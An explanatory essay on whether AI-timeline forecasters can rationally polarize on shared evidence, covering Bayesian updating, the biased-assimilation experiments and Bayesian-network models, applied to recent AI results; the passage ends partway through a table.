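# Can forecasters who see the same AI evidence rationally move further apart?

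## What it means for two forecasters to move apart on the same evidence

Transformative AI is artificial intelligence that changes the economy and society about as much as the industrial revolution did. Forecasters with short timelines expect it within a few years, while those with long timelines expect it only after decades. Both groups read the same benchmark scores, papers and company reports, but a new result can leave each group surer of what it already thought. Psychologists have recorded this pattern in disputes about the death penalty and nuclear power. Many of them considered it simply irrational, which Jern, Chang and Kemp (2014) dispute in *Belief polarization is not always irrational*.

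A recent case comes from mathematics. On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture that bears on how the prime numbers are distributed. He found the proof with Claude, the company's AI. It is 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. The next day, independent mathematicians announced that several checking programs had verified it, as Williams (2026) reports in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*.

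Two days after the release, two commentators drew opposite lessons. The mathematician Olle Häggström, who was already writing about very short timelines, argued that mathematical ability has much in common with ability at AI research. In his view the proof suggests that AI may be able to start improving itself within months (Häggström (2026), in *Has the Riemann hypothesis fallen?*, says the result frightens him for that reason). The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus had spent September doubting Elon Musk's prediction of superhuman AI at all digital work by the end of 2027, in *Elon Musk is on a prediction rampage* (2026). He called the proof amazing and then explained why it might not carry over to much else. It had needed months of guidance from a gifted mathematician, and it had needed Lean and a library of over two million lines of formal mathematics, for which medicine has no equivalent.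 Methods that rely on verification had helped mathematics more than other fields, as he had predicted in 2024, Marcus (2026) wrote in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!*

Neither man gave a probability before and after the proof, so we can't tell from their posts how far either of them moved, or whether Marcus moved at all. But the posts do raise the question of whether both can be responding to the proof as they should and, if so, when shared evidence rationally pushes people further apart.

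### Bayes' rule in odds form

The standard account of how a rational person changes her mind is Bayes' rule. Let H be a hypothesis, say that transformative AI will arrive by the end of 2030, and let E be a piece of evidence, say an AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis in 2026. Her *prior* is the probability she gives H before learning E, and her *posterior* is the probability she gives it afterwards. The arithmetic is easiest in *odds*: the probability that H is true divided by the probability that it is false. A probability of 50% is odds of 1, 80% is odds of 4, and 10% is odds of 1/9. In this form the rule is a single multiplication:

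$$\frac{P(H \mid E)}{P(\text{not } H \mid E)} = \frac{P(E \mid H)}{P(E \mid \text{not } H)} \times \frac{P(H)}{P(\text{not } H)}$$

The posterior odds are on the left, and the prior odds are at the far right. The factor between them is the *likelihood ratio*, which is the probability of the result if the hypothesis is true divided by its probability if the hypothesis is false. This ratio alone determines the direction of the change. She raises her probability if the ratio is above 1, lowers it if the ratio is below 1, and leaves it unchanged if the ratio is exactly 1.

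A very surprising result can have a ratio close to 1. Almost everyone found the timing of the Riemann proof surprising. According to Häggström, the central estimate on the forecasting site Metaculus had been 2035 only days earlier. The Riemann hypothesis was one of the Millennium Prize problems, and Williams notes that superforecasters, people with outstanding records at prediction, had given only a 10% chance that any more of these problems would be solved by the end of the year.

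Suppose three forecasters all accept that 10% and give H a prior of 50%. Nora thinks a solution this year has a 16% chance if H is true and a 4% chance if it is false. Omar thinks the chance is 10% either way. Pia has Nora's numbers reversed, 4% if H is true and 16% if it is false. The proof surprises all three equally, but their likelihood ratios differ. Nora's is 4, so she rises to 80%. Omar's is 1, so he stays at 50%. Pia's is 1/4, so she falls to 20%.

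Positions close to Omar's appear in the real debate. In *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, from July 2026, the podcaster Rob Wiblin discussed an earlier mathematical result, an OpenAI model's refutation of a well-known geometrical conjecture. He said he would assume that AI was going to be superhuman at mathematics and pay more attention to whether it could run a café. On that view, one more theorem should change a forecast very little. There are also real arguments like Pia's, though her position looks stranger because she needs a reason why an impressive feat would be *more* probable in a world where transformative AI is far off. In a passage that the interviewer Dwarkesh Patel quotes in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, the AI researcher Beren Millidge considered how much doctors and other experts are paid to write training examples. Millidge moved slightly toward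 longer timelines, because a system that needs so much hand-made instruction seems to lack the general ability to learn.

### The background model behind every likelihood ratio

Where do Nora's 16% and 4% come from? They don't come from the hypothesis alone. Nothing about number theory follows from the bare claim that transformative AI will arrive by 2030. To get from the claim to a probability for the proof, Nora needs a *background model*: her beliefs about how the world produces evidence, such as what benchmarks measure, how skill in one field carries over to another, or how fast firms adopt AI. Strictly, then, the ratio should carry the background model B as an extra condition:

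$$\frac{P(E \mid H, B)}{P(E \mid \text{not } H, B)}$$

Jern and colleagues illustrate the point with an unfinished chess game between Smith and Jones. Alice and Bob glance at the board and agree that white stands better. Alice believes that Smith is playing white, so she concludes that Smith is the stronger player. Bob believes that Smith is playing black, so he concludes that Jones is. Neither has reasoned badly. They agree about the position and about what good chess looks like, but they disagree about who is playing white, which the board doesn't show.

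Background beliefs should influence how people interpret evidence, as Henderson (2026) points out in *Polarization and Disagreement*, and bias begins only when they have more influence than they should. It is hard to say how much is too much, but the mere fact that two people draw opposite conclusions from the same evidence doesn't show that either is biased.

In the Riemann case, the background models are fairly easy to identify, and they overlap more than the conclusions do. Marcus thinks the methods behind the proof work where a computer can check the answer, which is straightforward in mathematics and difficult elsewhere. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the best-known people warning about AI, also expects the methods to work on "anything you can definitely test", in a statement that Mowshowitz (2026) quotes in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*. But he adds that making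 better AI is one of the testable things. Marcus's examples of fields where the mathematical library would be of little use are biology, business and robotics, and he doesn't list AI research. So much of the dispute may be about whether improving an AI system is more like proving a theorem or running a company.

Wiblin says one of the main open questions in forecasting is how much training AI on tasks with checkable answers also improves its performance on messy ones. Nobody outside the AI companies seems to know. If the improvement is small, AI could become a superhuman coder and remain mediocre at running a small business, but more of the same training might be enough to reach human level in both if the improvement is large.

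Forecasts that look purely numerical also rest on background models. The evaluation organisation METR measures the "time horizon" of AI systems, the length of task (in hours of human work) that a system completes half the time. *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* finds that four reasonable statistical models fit these measurements equally well but disagree strongly about the future. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, builds on the same measurements, and METR (2026) has warned that the group's model is highly sensitive to how sharply time-horizon growth will steepen, on which there is little data. Changing this parameter alone can move the date at which AI takes over coding from 2028 to 2050. The group's own *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) acknowledges that people strongly disagree about the steepening and that this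 can lead to vastly different predictions.

### Lasting disagreement, widening gaps and polarization

"They disagree even more now" can mean several things, and it pays to keep them apart.

*Lasting disagreement* means that two people have seen the same evidence and still give different probabilities. Different priors are enough to explain it, and the two may well be closer than they were before. A *widening gap* means that the difference between their probabilities has grown. *Polarization* is a widening gap in which the person with the higher probability raises it and the person with the lower probability lowers it. Jern and colleagues call this "belief divergence" in their fuller classification of updates. *Predictable polarization* is polarization whose direction the two people could foresee before they saw the evidence.

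Polarization always widens the gap, but the gap can also widen under *parallel updating*, when both people move in the same direction. It can widen even when they read the evidence in exactly the same way.

Nora, as before, has a prior of 50% and a likelihood ratio of 4. Tom has the same ratio but a prior of 10%. Nora's odds go from 1 to 4, which is 80%. Tom's go from 1/9 to 4/9, which is about 31%. They began 40 percentage points apart and are now 49 points apart, although they agree about what the result means. A second result with the same ratio takes them to 94% and 64%, and the gap shrinks to 30 points.

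The percentage scale produces the bulge. Nora's odds are nine times Tom's at every stage, because both multiply their odds by the same likelihood ratio. The log of the posterior odds is the log of the prior odds plus the log of the likelihood ratio, so a shared ratio shifts both people by the same amount, and the distance between them in log-odds stays at log 9 (about 2.2 in natural logarithms). Percentages compress differences near 0 and 100 and stretch them in the middle. Tom was near 0, where even strong evidence adds few percentage points.

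The log-odds distance between two forecasters grows only if the one who began higher also has the larger likelihood ratio. For the two to polarize, that forecaster's ratio must also be above 1 and the other's below 1.

Percentage points matter for decisions, because the expected harm from a disaster is proportional to its probability. But we need log-odds to tell whether two people interpret a result differently. If a survey showed optimists and sceptics ten percentage points further apart after a big AI result, that alone would not be a sign that they had interpreted it differently.

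Häggström and Marcus may fall somewhere between these cases. Suppose, for illustration, that one forecaster starts at 50% with a likelihood ratio of 4 and the other starts at 10% with a ratio of 1. They end at 80% and 10%. They interpret the proof differently and the gap between them has widened on either scale, but they haven't polarized, because the sceptic hasn't moved. Most of what Marcus wrote fits this reading. He argued that the proof is weak evidence of general ability, which is a reason to leave one's timelines unchanged but not yet a reason to lengthen them.

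### The martingale property

Bayes' rule also limits what a forecaster may expect of her own future opinions. Before the evidence comes in, she can reason as follows:

$$P(H) = P(H \text{ and } E) + P(H \text{ and not } E)$$

$$P(H) = P(E)\,P(H \mid E) + P(\text{not } E)\,P(H \mid \text{not } E)$$

The right-hand side of the second line averages her two possible posteriors, weighted by how likely she thinks each one is. So a standard Bayesian's present probability equals the probability she expects, on average, to hold after the next evidence, a fact called the *martingale property*.

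Dorst's *Polarization is Not (Standard) Bayesian* uses the example of a coin that is either fair or biased 70% toward heads, with a prior of 50% for each. A toss has a 60% chance of landing heads, which would lower the probability of "fair" to 41.7%, and a 40% chance of landing tails, which would raise it to 62.5%. The average of these two results, weighted by their chances, is 50%, the same as the prior.

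Under this property, a forecaster cannot expect, on average, to move in a particular direction. If she expects to have shorter timelines next year, she should shorten them today. But she can still be nearly sure which way she will move. Before the Riemann proof, Nora gave a 90% chance to a year without a solution, which would have lowered her forecast from 50% to about 47%. The 10% chance of a jump to 80% balanced this likely but small drop.

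Pia treats a proof as a sign that transformative AI is further away, so she has to treat the absence of a proof as a weak sign that it is nearer (she would have gone from 50% to about 53%). She can't take a proof to show that AI is narrow and also take the lack of one to show that AI is weak. If both outcomes would lengthen her timelines, they should be longer already. The same reasoning applies to someone who would shorten their timelines either way, taking a proof as a sign of acceleration and the lack of one as a sign that a laboratory is hiding its best work.

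Polarization over a single result is compatible with all this as long as neither person knew the result beforehand, but predictable polarization is not. Suppose two friends have the same forecast, and one is about to join an AI company while the other is about to join a department full of sceptics. If each expects on average to adopt their new colleagues' views, each violates the martingale property today. Dorst argues that much political polarization is predictable in this way, and that standard Bayesian models therefore can't explain it. His own explanation relies on ambiguous evidence, which is evidence that leaves the rational response uncertain.

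### Forecasts about dates

So far H has been a yes-or-no claim with a deadline. Real timelines spread probability over many years, and a single date only summarizes them. In April 2026 Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project moved his median for an "automated coder" from late 2029 to mid 2028, as Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) explain in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*. An AI company reaches this milestone when it would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for their work. A median is the date by which the forecaster thinks the event is as likely as not to have happened. It doesn't show how much probability the forecaster puts on much earlier or later dates. Wiblin agrees with the researcher Paul Christiano that timelines of one to four years are consistent with existing trends, but he also sees a very real chance of a slower path into the mid-2030s. "Short"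 and "long" therefore describe where most of someone's probability lies.

This matters for measuring divergence because one result can push different parts of a distribution in different directions. Suppose a forecaster puts the chance of transformative AI at 30% by 2030 and 60% by 2040. She then concludes from a new result that current methods will either succeed quickly or stall for a long time, and changes her figures to 40% and 50%. Her probability for 2030 has risen, but her median date has moved later, from the 2030s to 2040. If a colleague started with lower figures and cut both, the two have polarized on the 2030 question, since her figure rose and his fell, but have moved in parallel on the 2040 question, where both figures fell.

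## What the experiments on biased assimilation found

Much of what psychologists believe about shared evidence driving people apart goes back to one experiment at Stanford University. In *Biased Assimilation and Attitude Polarization*, Lord, Ross and Lepper (1979) predicted that the two sides of a dispute would move further apart after reading the same mixed findings, because people accept findings that support their view at face value and look for faults in the rest. Their participants reported moving further apart. Later researchers have confirmed that people rate evidence in a biased way, but have had much more trouble showing that the two sides move apart.

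### The death-penalty experiment

Lord and colleagues surveyed 151 undergraduates in class, asking whether they supported the death penalty, whether they thought it deterred murder, and whether they thought the research was on their side. They then picked 48 with strong and consistent views, 24 supporters and 24 opponents. Because the experiment included no undecided students, its findings cover only committed people on a familiar issue.

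Every student read about two invented studies, one concluding that the death penalty deters murder and the other that it doesn't. One method was to compare murder rates in 14 states before and after they adopted the death penalty, and the other was to compare rates in ten pairs of neighbouring states where only one had it. The experimenters varied which conclusion and which method came first, so each method supported deterrence for some students and undermined it for others. The difference in methods therefore couldn't explain any preference one side showed for a particular study.

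Each student first read a card giving only the result of one study and rated how far it had changed their views, on a 17-point scale from −8 to +8. They then read about the study's method, some criticisms of it and the researchers' replies. After that, they rated how well the study had been done and how convincing it was, wrote a short explanation, and rated the change in their views again. The student repeated these steps with the other study.

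Supporters rated the quality of the pro-deterrence study at +1.5 and the anti-deterrence study at −1.6, a gap of 3.1 points. Opponents rated both studies negatively, at −2.1 and −0.3, a gap of 1.8 points in favor of the anti-deterrence study. The two gaps average about 2.5 points. Ratings of how convincing the studies were differed slightly more, by 3.2 points among supporters and 2.2 among opponents.

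The students' ratings of how their belief in deterrence had changed look like this, with plus signs for a stronger belief:

| What the student had just read | Supporters | Opponents |
|---|---|---|
| Result of the pro-deterrence study | +1.9 | +0.7 |
| Result of the anti-deterrence study | −0.9 | −1.6 |
| Details and criticism of the pro-deterrence study | +0.7 | −1.0 |
| Details and criticism of the anti-deterrence study | +0.7 | −0.8 |

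After seeing only the results, both groups shifted their views in the direction of each result. But each group shifted further on the result that supported its view, so the supporters' shifts add up to +1.0 and the opponents' to −0.9. Mixed evidence can therefore move two groups further apart even if neither ever shifts against a result.

After reading the details and criticism, supporters reported a stronger belief in deterrence even when the study was against it, and opponents reported a weaker belief even when the study was for it. These shifts add up to +1.4 for supporters and −1.8 for opponents. For support for the death penalty itself, the corresponding figures are +1.5 and −1.7.

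The students also rated their total change since the start, which Jern and colleagues plotted separately for the two orders of presentation. After one study, both groups had moved in the same direction. Only after the second were their total changes in opposite directions. Supporters who read the pro-deterrence study first then strengthened their belief slightly after reading the study against it, which is hard to explain with a simple Bayesian account. The 1979 paper doesn't report how much the answers varied, so this may just be noise.

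### Evaluation, assimilation and polarization

The experiment supports three claims to very different degrees. The first is that participants showed *biased evaluation*, which means judging evidence to be of better quality when it fits one's prior belief. The second is that they showed *biased assimilation*, which means using evidence evaluated this way to strengthen the belief that shaped the evaluation. Critics regard this as counting the same evidence twice. The third is that the two groups polarized.

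A forecaster can evaluate evidence with a bias and still not polarize. Suppose AI systems pass a new benchmark, and someone with long timelines discounts it as poorly designed, though he would have judged the design less harshly had they failed. He may still shorten his timelines a little, because the result still counts as weak evidence. His bias makes the update smaller but doesn't reverse its direction.

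Lord and colleagues measured biased evaluation directly, and their results leave little doubt that it occurred. Their evidence for biased assimilation is less direct, since it rests on the match between the students' ratings of the studies and the shifts they reported. Their only evidence for polarization was the students' own accounts of how their views had changed. They also had no control group. Every student read one study on each side, so we can't tell how the students' views would have changed if they had read something else or just thought about the death penalty for an hour.

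People also evaluate ordinary arguments in a biased way. In two experiments, Edwards and Smith (1996), in *A Disconfirmation Bias in the Evaluation of Arguments*, found that people scrutinized arguments against their prior beliefs for longer and judged them to be weaker. These findings don't settle whether people are being irrational. Benoît and Dubra (2016), in *A Theory of Rational Attitude Polarization*, argue that even the polarization reported in 1979 is consistent with an unbiased evaluation of the evidence.

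### Reported change and measured change

Asking people how much they have changed their minds is a risky basis for a finding, because people are poor at noticing how their own beliefs have changed. Someone who has just spent ten minutes criticizing a study may well feel surer than before and say so, yet give the same answer about the death penalty as last week.

*The Attitude Polarization Phenomenon* (Miller, McHoskey and colleagues, 1993) reports four studies that compared how much people said their attitudes had changed with how much their measured attitudes changed. Participants read essays on two controversial issues and rated them with a substantial bias, which was correlated with the change they reported. On the death penalty, participants said that they had polarized, and those with extreme views generally said so more strongly than moderates. On affirmative action, they didn't report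 polarizing. Comparing attitudes measured before and after the reading showed no polarization. The researchers also checked participants' reports against essays they wrote afterwards. People who had really become more extreme should have written particularly strong essays, but those who reported becoming more extreme didn't.

Kuhn and Lao (1996), in *Effects of Evidence on Attitudes*, thought researchers had been lumping two kinds of change together. They call it genuine polarization when a person with a moderate view becomes more extreme, but prefer "articulating a position" when a person with no view arrives at a moderate one. They found genuine polarization after mixed evidence to be "real but infrequent". They also offered data suggesting that engaging with the topic is enough to produce the change, even without new evidence. If so, the 1979 result is harder to interpret than it looks,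 because participants wrote explanations of their views during the study.

The original finding replicates very well when people are asked the original question, how much their own views changed. In 2014, Guess and Coppock gave the same mixed evidence, with minor updates, to 50 supporters and 68 opponents of the death penalty recruited online (*Does Counter-Attitudinal Information Cause Backlash?*, 2018). The gaps in quality ratings were 3.2 points for supporters and 2.8 for opponents. After reading the details and criticism, supporters reported shifting 2.8 points toward belief in deterrence and opponents 3.5 points away from it, roughly twice as far as the Stanford students. But Guess and Coppock knew of no replication that had found attitude polarization by comparing people's answers before and after they saw the evidence.

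People can also misjudge themselves in the other direction. UCLA Anderson Review describes a working paper by Matthew Lilley and Brian Wheaton, who asked 2,000 people whether factual information would change their political beliefs. The participants said it would, but their beliefs stayed the same, which isn't polarization but is hardly good updating either.

Jern and colleagues summarize other experiments with mixed evidence, whose results varied. Geoffrey Munro and Peter Ditto (1997) had people read one study that supported common stereotypes about homosexuals and one that refuted them. Participants' general attitudes moved apart, but their beliefs about how homosexuals behave did not. The beliefs are the closer parallel to forecasting, since the date transformative AI arrives is a matter of fact. John McHoskey (1995) used arguments about the assassination of John F. Kennedy, and Charles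 Taber and colleagues (2009) used eight political issues. In both cases, only people with strong prior beliefs diverged. In a study by Akiva Liberman and Shelly Chaiken (1992), people who didn't drink coffee became surer that it causes a disease, while heavy coffee drinkers didn't change their views. If the non-drinkers were more worried to begin with, the gap widened without polarization, because only one group moved.

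### Experiments with control groups

Guess and Coppock argue that the main flaw in the 1979 design is its lack of a control group. They ran three experiments that randomly assigned people to different evidence, so that they could compare groups instead of relying on people's own reports of how their views had changed. They tested for *backlash*, meaning movement in the direction opposite to the evidence.

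The first experiment, on gun control, used a nationally representative sample of 2,122 Americans in June 2016, about ten days after a mass shooting in Orlando, Florida. People saw graphs from an invented paper suggesting that strict gun laws work, graphs suggesting that they don't, or no graphs. Neither set of graphs had a clear effect on an index of four policy questions. On a direct question about stricter laws, the graphs against gun control lowered support by about 7 percentage points among people who had favoured such laws. Support fell by about 3 points among those already opposed, a drop that could easily be chance. So the people whose views the evidence challenged moved at least as far as those who already agreed with it.

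The second experiment was on the minimum wage and had 1,169 participants, a count corrected in the paper's *Errata*. Everyone except a placebo group watched two persuasive videos. Compared with seeing one video on each side, seeing two videos for a higher wage raised the minimum people wanted by $1.40 among supporters of an increase and $0.60 among opponents. Seeing two videos against lowered it by $1.70 among supporters and $0.70 among opponents. This is parallel updating, but because supporters responded more strongly in both cases, the videos in favour widened the gap between the groups by 80 cents and the videos against narrowed it by a dollar.

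The third experiment returned to the death penalty, with 686 people and materials adapted from the 1979 Stanford experiment. Each participant read two reports, each of which could be for deterrence, against it or inconclusive. Some people read one report on each side, as the Stanford students had, and others read two inconclusive reports. Comparing these groups comes close to the test that the Stanford experiment lacked. If mixed evidence polarizes, it should leave supporters with a stronger belief in deterrence than inconclusive evidence does, and opponents with a weaker one. Instead, belief in deterrence was slightly stronger after mixed evidence in both groups, by 0.28 points among supporters and 0.30 among opponents on a seven-point scale. The supporters' difference could be due to chance, and there is no sign in these results that the two groups moved apart.

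The estimates for single reports point the same way. One more report in favour raised belief in deterrence by 0.12 points among supporters and 0.31 among opponents, while one more report against lowered it by 0.36 among supporters and 0.20 among opponents. Each group moved further in response to reports it disagreed with. The Stanford students had described the reverse in themselves when they had seen only the bare results. The difference may be partly because supporters started near the top of the scale and opponents near the bottom, so neither had much room to move further in its own direction. Even so, it's difficult to see biased assimilation in these estimates. People who saw mixed evidence in the same experiment rated the study they disagreed with about three points lower, yet reports that people disagreed with still shifted their beliefs.

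Across the three experiments, 23 of 24 estimates were in the direction of the evidence, and 11 of the 24 were statistically significant. The one exception was tiny and well within the range of chance. A smaller study, *Testing the Marshall Hypothesis and Its Antithesis* (2010), also found no significant shift toward more extreme views among 187 undergraduates who read information on one side of the death-penalty debate. Opponents became less opposed, and supporters didn't change significantly.

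These averages can move with the evidence even if one person in ten moves against it, so Guess and Coppock also checked whether the evidence made opinions more spread out. They found no reliable sign of this in the death-penalty experiment. But in the minimum-wage experiment, one group watched two older presenters argue opposite sides, and the standard deviation of its members' preferred minimum wages was $4.28, compared with $2.77 in the placebo group. This could mean that some people moved the wrong way, or only that some moved the right way much further than others.

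### One accident and two conclusions

In most of these experiments, people read two pieces of evidence that contradict each other. Jern and colleagues list eight studies in which beliefs diverged, and both sides got a single piece of evidence in only two of them. A forecaster who reads about a new AI system, by contrast, usually has one event to interpret, and nobody disputes that it happened.

In a study by Scott Plous (1991), supporters and opponents of nuclear power read identical descriptions of a real technological breakdown that had been safely contained. Supporters became more certain that nuclear power is safe, and opponents became more certain that it is unsafe.

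The two sides can disagree without either thinking the report was bad. A contained accident includes both a failure and a successful rescue, and people can agree that both happened but disagree about which matters more for the next accident. Someone who thought breakdowns shouldn't happen at all will learn mostly that they do happen, while someone who expects machines to break now and then will learn mostly that the containment works.

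This makes Plous's experiment the closest match to a single AI release. Neither Häggström nor Marcus doubted the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, but Häggström emphasized what the AI had achieved and Marcus emphasized the help it had needed. A measure of biased evaluation, in which people rate how good the evidence is, might therefore have shown no difference between them.

The other study with a single piece of evidence, by Daniel Batson (1975), is less like an AI release. Participants read a story in which church leaders had covered up evidence against the idea that Jesus is the son of God. The less religious participants lost some of their belief, and the more religious ones became more certain. Because the story pointed clearly in one direction, the believers' response counts as backlash, which later experiments have mostly failed to find.

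Those later experiments are less informative about Plous's findings, because we can only say that 23 of 24 estimates ran in the direction of the evidence if we know which direction that is. The direction is fairly obvious for a graph showing more murders in states with the death penalty, but not for a contained accident. A useful next step would be a large randomized experiment in which both camps read about one event of this kind, a control group reads about something irrelevant, and everyone gives probabilities before and after. Without that, the low rate of backlash in experiments on guns and wages is only a rough guide to how forecasters respond to AI news.

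### How common the three patterns are

Biased evaluation is common. Experiments have found it among students and online workers, in evaluations of studies, essays and arguments, and the effect was about as large in 2014 as in 1979. A forecaster with strong views about AI timelines should probably assume that she does it too.

The frequency of biased assimilation is harder to estimate because few experiments trace a change of belief back to the ratings of evidence that supposedly caused it. People's self-reports fit it well. The randomized experiments mostly don't, since evidence against people's views changed their beliefs about as much as evidence supporting those views, and somewhat more on the death penalty. Biased assimilation probably happens, but it affects people's beliefs much less than their biased ratings would suggest.

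Polarization looks uncommon in studies that compare people's answers before and after they see the evidence, or that use control groups. It may be more common among people with strong views, and nobody has good figures for events that can reasonably be interpreted in two ways. A widening gap is easier to produce, and the minimum-wage videos produced one without causing any backlash on average.

Some evidence even suggests that people polarize less than they should. Gelpí, León-Villagrá and colleagues (2025), in *Resource-rational belief revision can mitigate as well as amplify polarization*, used a task in which nobody had a side to defend. They told 314 American adults about a patient with one of four invented diseases, which belonged to two families. Charts showed one group of participants that the first family had a prior probability of 65%, and showed a second group the same for the other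 family. Everyone then saw two conflicting test results. In one version of the task, the charts implied that these results should raise each group's confidence in the family it already favoured from 65% to 83%.

In that version, 44.8% of participants grew more confident, compared with 30.5% in a control version where the test results called for no change. But the average shift in confidence differed by only 0.05 standard deviations between the two versions, far too little to distinguish from zero. When the test results called for *less* confidence, participants' confidence fell by an average of 0.86 standard deviations more than in the control version. Of the models that Gelpí and colleagues compared, the best-fitting ones described a reasoner who can consider only two possible diagnoses at once. Such a reasoner will often miss an inference that depends on weighing all four, including the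 one that should have moved the groups apart in this experiment.

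## How a third variable can reverse what a result means

Gelpí and colleagues took their disease task from Jern and colleagues, who designed it to test a general explanation of polarization. Two people can agree about what evidence each possible state of the world would produce and still draw opposite conclusions from the same result if its meaning depends on a third variable they already disagree about. In the chess game, that variable was who had the white pieces. For an AI result, it could be how fast firms adopt new tools or how trustworthy the company reporting it is.

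### Bayesian networks

A *Bayesian network* is a diagram of what depends on what. Each uncertain quantity is a *node*, and an arrow from one node to another means the probabilities for the second depend on the value of the first. A node with no incoming arrows is a *root*, and a person's beliefs about it are a prior. Every other node has a table that gives its probabilities for each combination of values of the nodes pointing to it.

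The smallest useful network has one arrow, from a hypothesis H to the data D. Suppose H is whether a patient has Disease 1 or Disease 2, and D is the result of a test that comes out positive for 90% of patients with Disease 1 and 10% of patients with Disease 2. Two doctors may have very different priors, but if they both accept these rates, a positive test gives them both a likelihood ratio of 9 in favor of Disease 1, so they must both move toward that diagnosis.

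Jern and colleagues then added a third node, V, and considered the ways of connecting it to the other two. They let two people differ only in their priors for the roots, so both accept the same arrows and the same tables. This condition is strict, because people who disagreed about the tables could unsurprisingly draw opposite conclusions. Even so, polarization is possible in some of the networks. Two people can't move in opposite directions if every path from a root to the data runs through the hypothesis, but they sometimes can if V can reach the data by a path that avoids the hypothesis.

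The proof is short. Add a switch to the diagram with two positions, Alice and Bob, which sets the priors for the roots. Alice and Bob differ in nothing else, so the switch can affect the data only through the roots. If every path from the roots runs through H, then once we fix H, the position of the switch makes no difference to the data:

$$P(D \mid H, \text{Alice}) = P(D \mid H, \text{Bob})$$

The same holds if H is false, so the two have the same likelihood ratio. But suppose V is a separate root with its own arrow to the data. Then each person has to average over V:

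$$P(D \mid H) = P(V)\,P(D \mid H, V) + P(\text{not } V)\,P(D \mid H, \text{not } V)$$

Alice and Bob agree about how probable the data are in each case, but they weight the cases differently. Their averages can differ enough that one person's likelihood ratio is above 1 and the other's is below 1.

Many psychologists had assumed that two people who start on opposite sides can rationally move toward each other but never further apart. The proof shows that a network that rules out polarization also rules out one person raising her estimate while the other lowers his to meet it. Anyone who accepts that kind of convergence as rational therefore has to accept that polarization is sometimes rational too.

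### Two conflicting studies

Jern and colleagues applied this to the death-penalty experiment of Lord, Ross and Lepper. In their network, H is whether the death penalty deters murder and V is whether most experts believe that it does. They assume that researchers tend to find what they expect. A study therefore has a 90% chance of reaching the true conclusion if most experts are right, but only a 50% chance if they are wrong, because their expectations then bias it toward the false one.

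Alice gives deterrence a probability of 0.8, but thinks she is out of step with the experts and gives only 0.2 to their believing in it. Bob has these numbers reversed. Both then read one study for deterrence and one against. If the experts are right, this pair of results has a probability of 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09. If they are wrong, it is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. For Alice, then:

$$P(\text{mixed} \mid \text{deters}) = 0.2 \times 0.09 + 0.8 \times 0.25 = 0.218$$

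$$P(\text{mixed} \mid \text{doesn't deter}) = 0.2 \times 0.25 + 0.8 \times 0.09 = 0.122$$

Her likelihood ratio is about 1.79, so her probability rises from 0.80 to 0.88. Bob's two figures are reversed, so his falls from 0.20 to 0.12.

Alice and Bob both take the mixed findings as a sign that the experts are wrong, and each raises the probability of that from 68% to 86%. But Alice thinks the experts reject deterrence, so to her their being wrong means that deterrence works, while Bob thinks they accept it, so to him it means that deterrence doesn't work.

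A single study would not have polarized Alice and Bob. After one study in favour, both would have risen, Alice to 0.93 and Bob to 0.33. This fits the original experiment fairly well, since the groups there also polarized only after the second study.

A second network doesn't need the assumption, which may seem far-fetched, that the Stanford students thought the experts were against them. In it, V is the strength of the deterrent effect, on a scale from 1 (very weak) to 4 (very strong), and "the death penalty deters" means that V is 3 or 4. Alice puts most of her probability on 4 and Bob most of his on 1. One study points to a very weak effect and the other to a very strong one. Alice treats the first as a fluke and Bob the second. With the paper's numbers, her probability that the death penalty deters rises from 80% to 85%, and his falls from 20% to 15%. "Transformative AI by 2030" also reduces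 a range of dates to a yes-or-no question, so one very encouraging AI result and one very discouraging one could move two forecasters apart in a similar way.

The network for Batson's religious experiment is less convincing. In it, people with a Christian worldview expect believers' faith to be challenged, so a story about a challenge slightly confirms the worldview. Alice goes from 82% to 87% and Bob from 18% to 14%. But the participants had read about specific evidence against a particular doctrine. The network records only that Christians face challenges, whereas a Bayesian has to update on everything she has learned.

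### How special the numbers have to be

Jern and colleagues tested whether polarization appears only when the probabilities are carefully chosen. For each of the three networks that allow polarization, they filled in the tables at random 20,000 times and gave two imaginary people random priors. They did this once with probabilities spread evenly between 0 and 1 and once with probabilities mostly near 0 or 1. The two people polarized in 4.8% to 11.7% of trials, depending on the network and the method.

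So polarization is a minority outcome in these networks, but not an extremely rare one. We can infer little from the figures about how large the polarization is, since the count included any pair in which both people moved by more than a thousandth of a percentage point. We can also infer little about how often it happens in real disputes, because their networks aren't drawn at random.

### More code, few extra releases

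In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (May 2026), Demirer, Musolff and Yang report a result that fits this pattern well. They followed more than 100,000 software developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code, and matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similar one from a year earlier. Tools that complete code as the developer types raised the number of commits (saved batches of changes) by about 40%. The total increase was 140% with agents that work alongside the developer and 180% with agents that work alone. But developers worked on only 50% more projects and put out only 30% more releases, the packaged versions meant for users.

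Demirer and colleagues attribute this to human bottlenecks, because people still have to review the code and decide what to launch. They also found that new apps had become more common in four app marketplaces, but total use of new apps had not grown. Either the additional apps are poor, or users take time to find and adopt good ones, and the data don't yet show which. The data also don't cover software that firms write for their own use.

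How should this affect AI timelines? Let H be short timelines and let V be *lag*, meaning that firms and customers take years to make full use of a new AI ability. The numbers below are invented. They give the probability of seeing coding activity rise sharply and releases rise little:

| | Adoption lags | Adoption is prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Short timelines | 0.6 | 0.1 |
| Long timelines | 0.3 | 0.5 |

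If AI is improving fast and adoption lags, we would expect a large increase in code held up by a human bottleneck. If AI is improving slowly, the increase in code is more surprising, so we give the result a probability of 0.3. Prompt adoption changes these probabilities, because firms quickly use whatever is useful. If AI is close to transforming the economy, releases should be rising sharply, so the result is improbable. But if AI is good at producing code and poor at producing software that anyone wants, weak releases are fairly likely.

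Two forecasters accept this table. Forecaster A gives 0.7 to short timelines and 0.8 to lag, while Forecaster B gives 0.2 to each. Both treat the two questions as independent beforehand. To update, each multiplies the prior probability of every combination by the probability of the result in that combination:

| Combination | A's prior | A's product | B's prior | B's product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
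| Short, lag | 0.56 | 0.336 | 0.04 | 0.024 |
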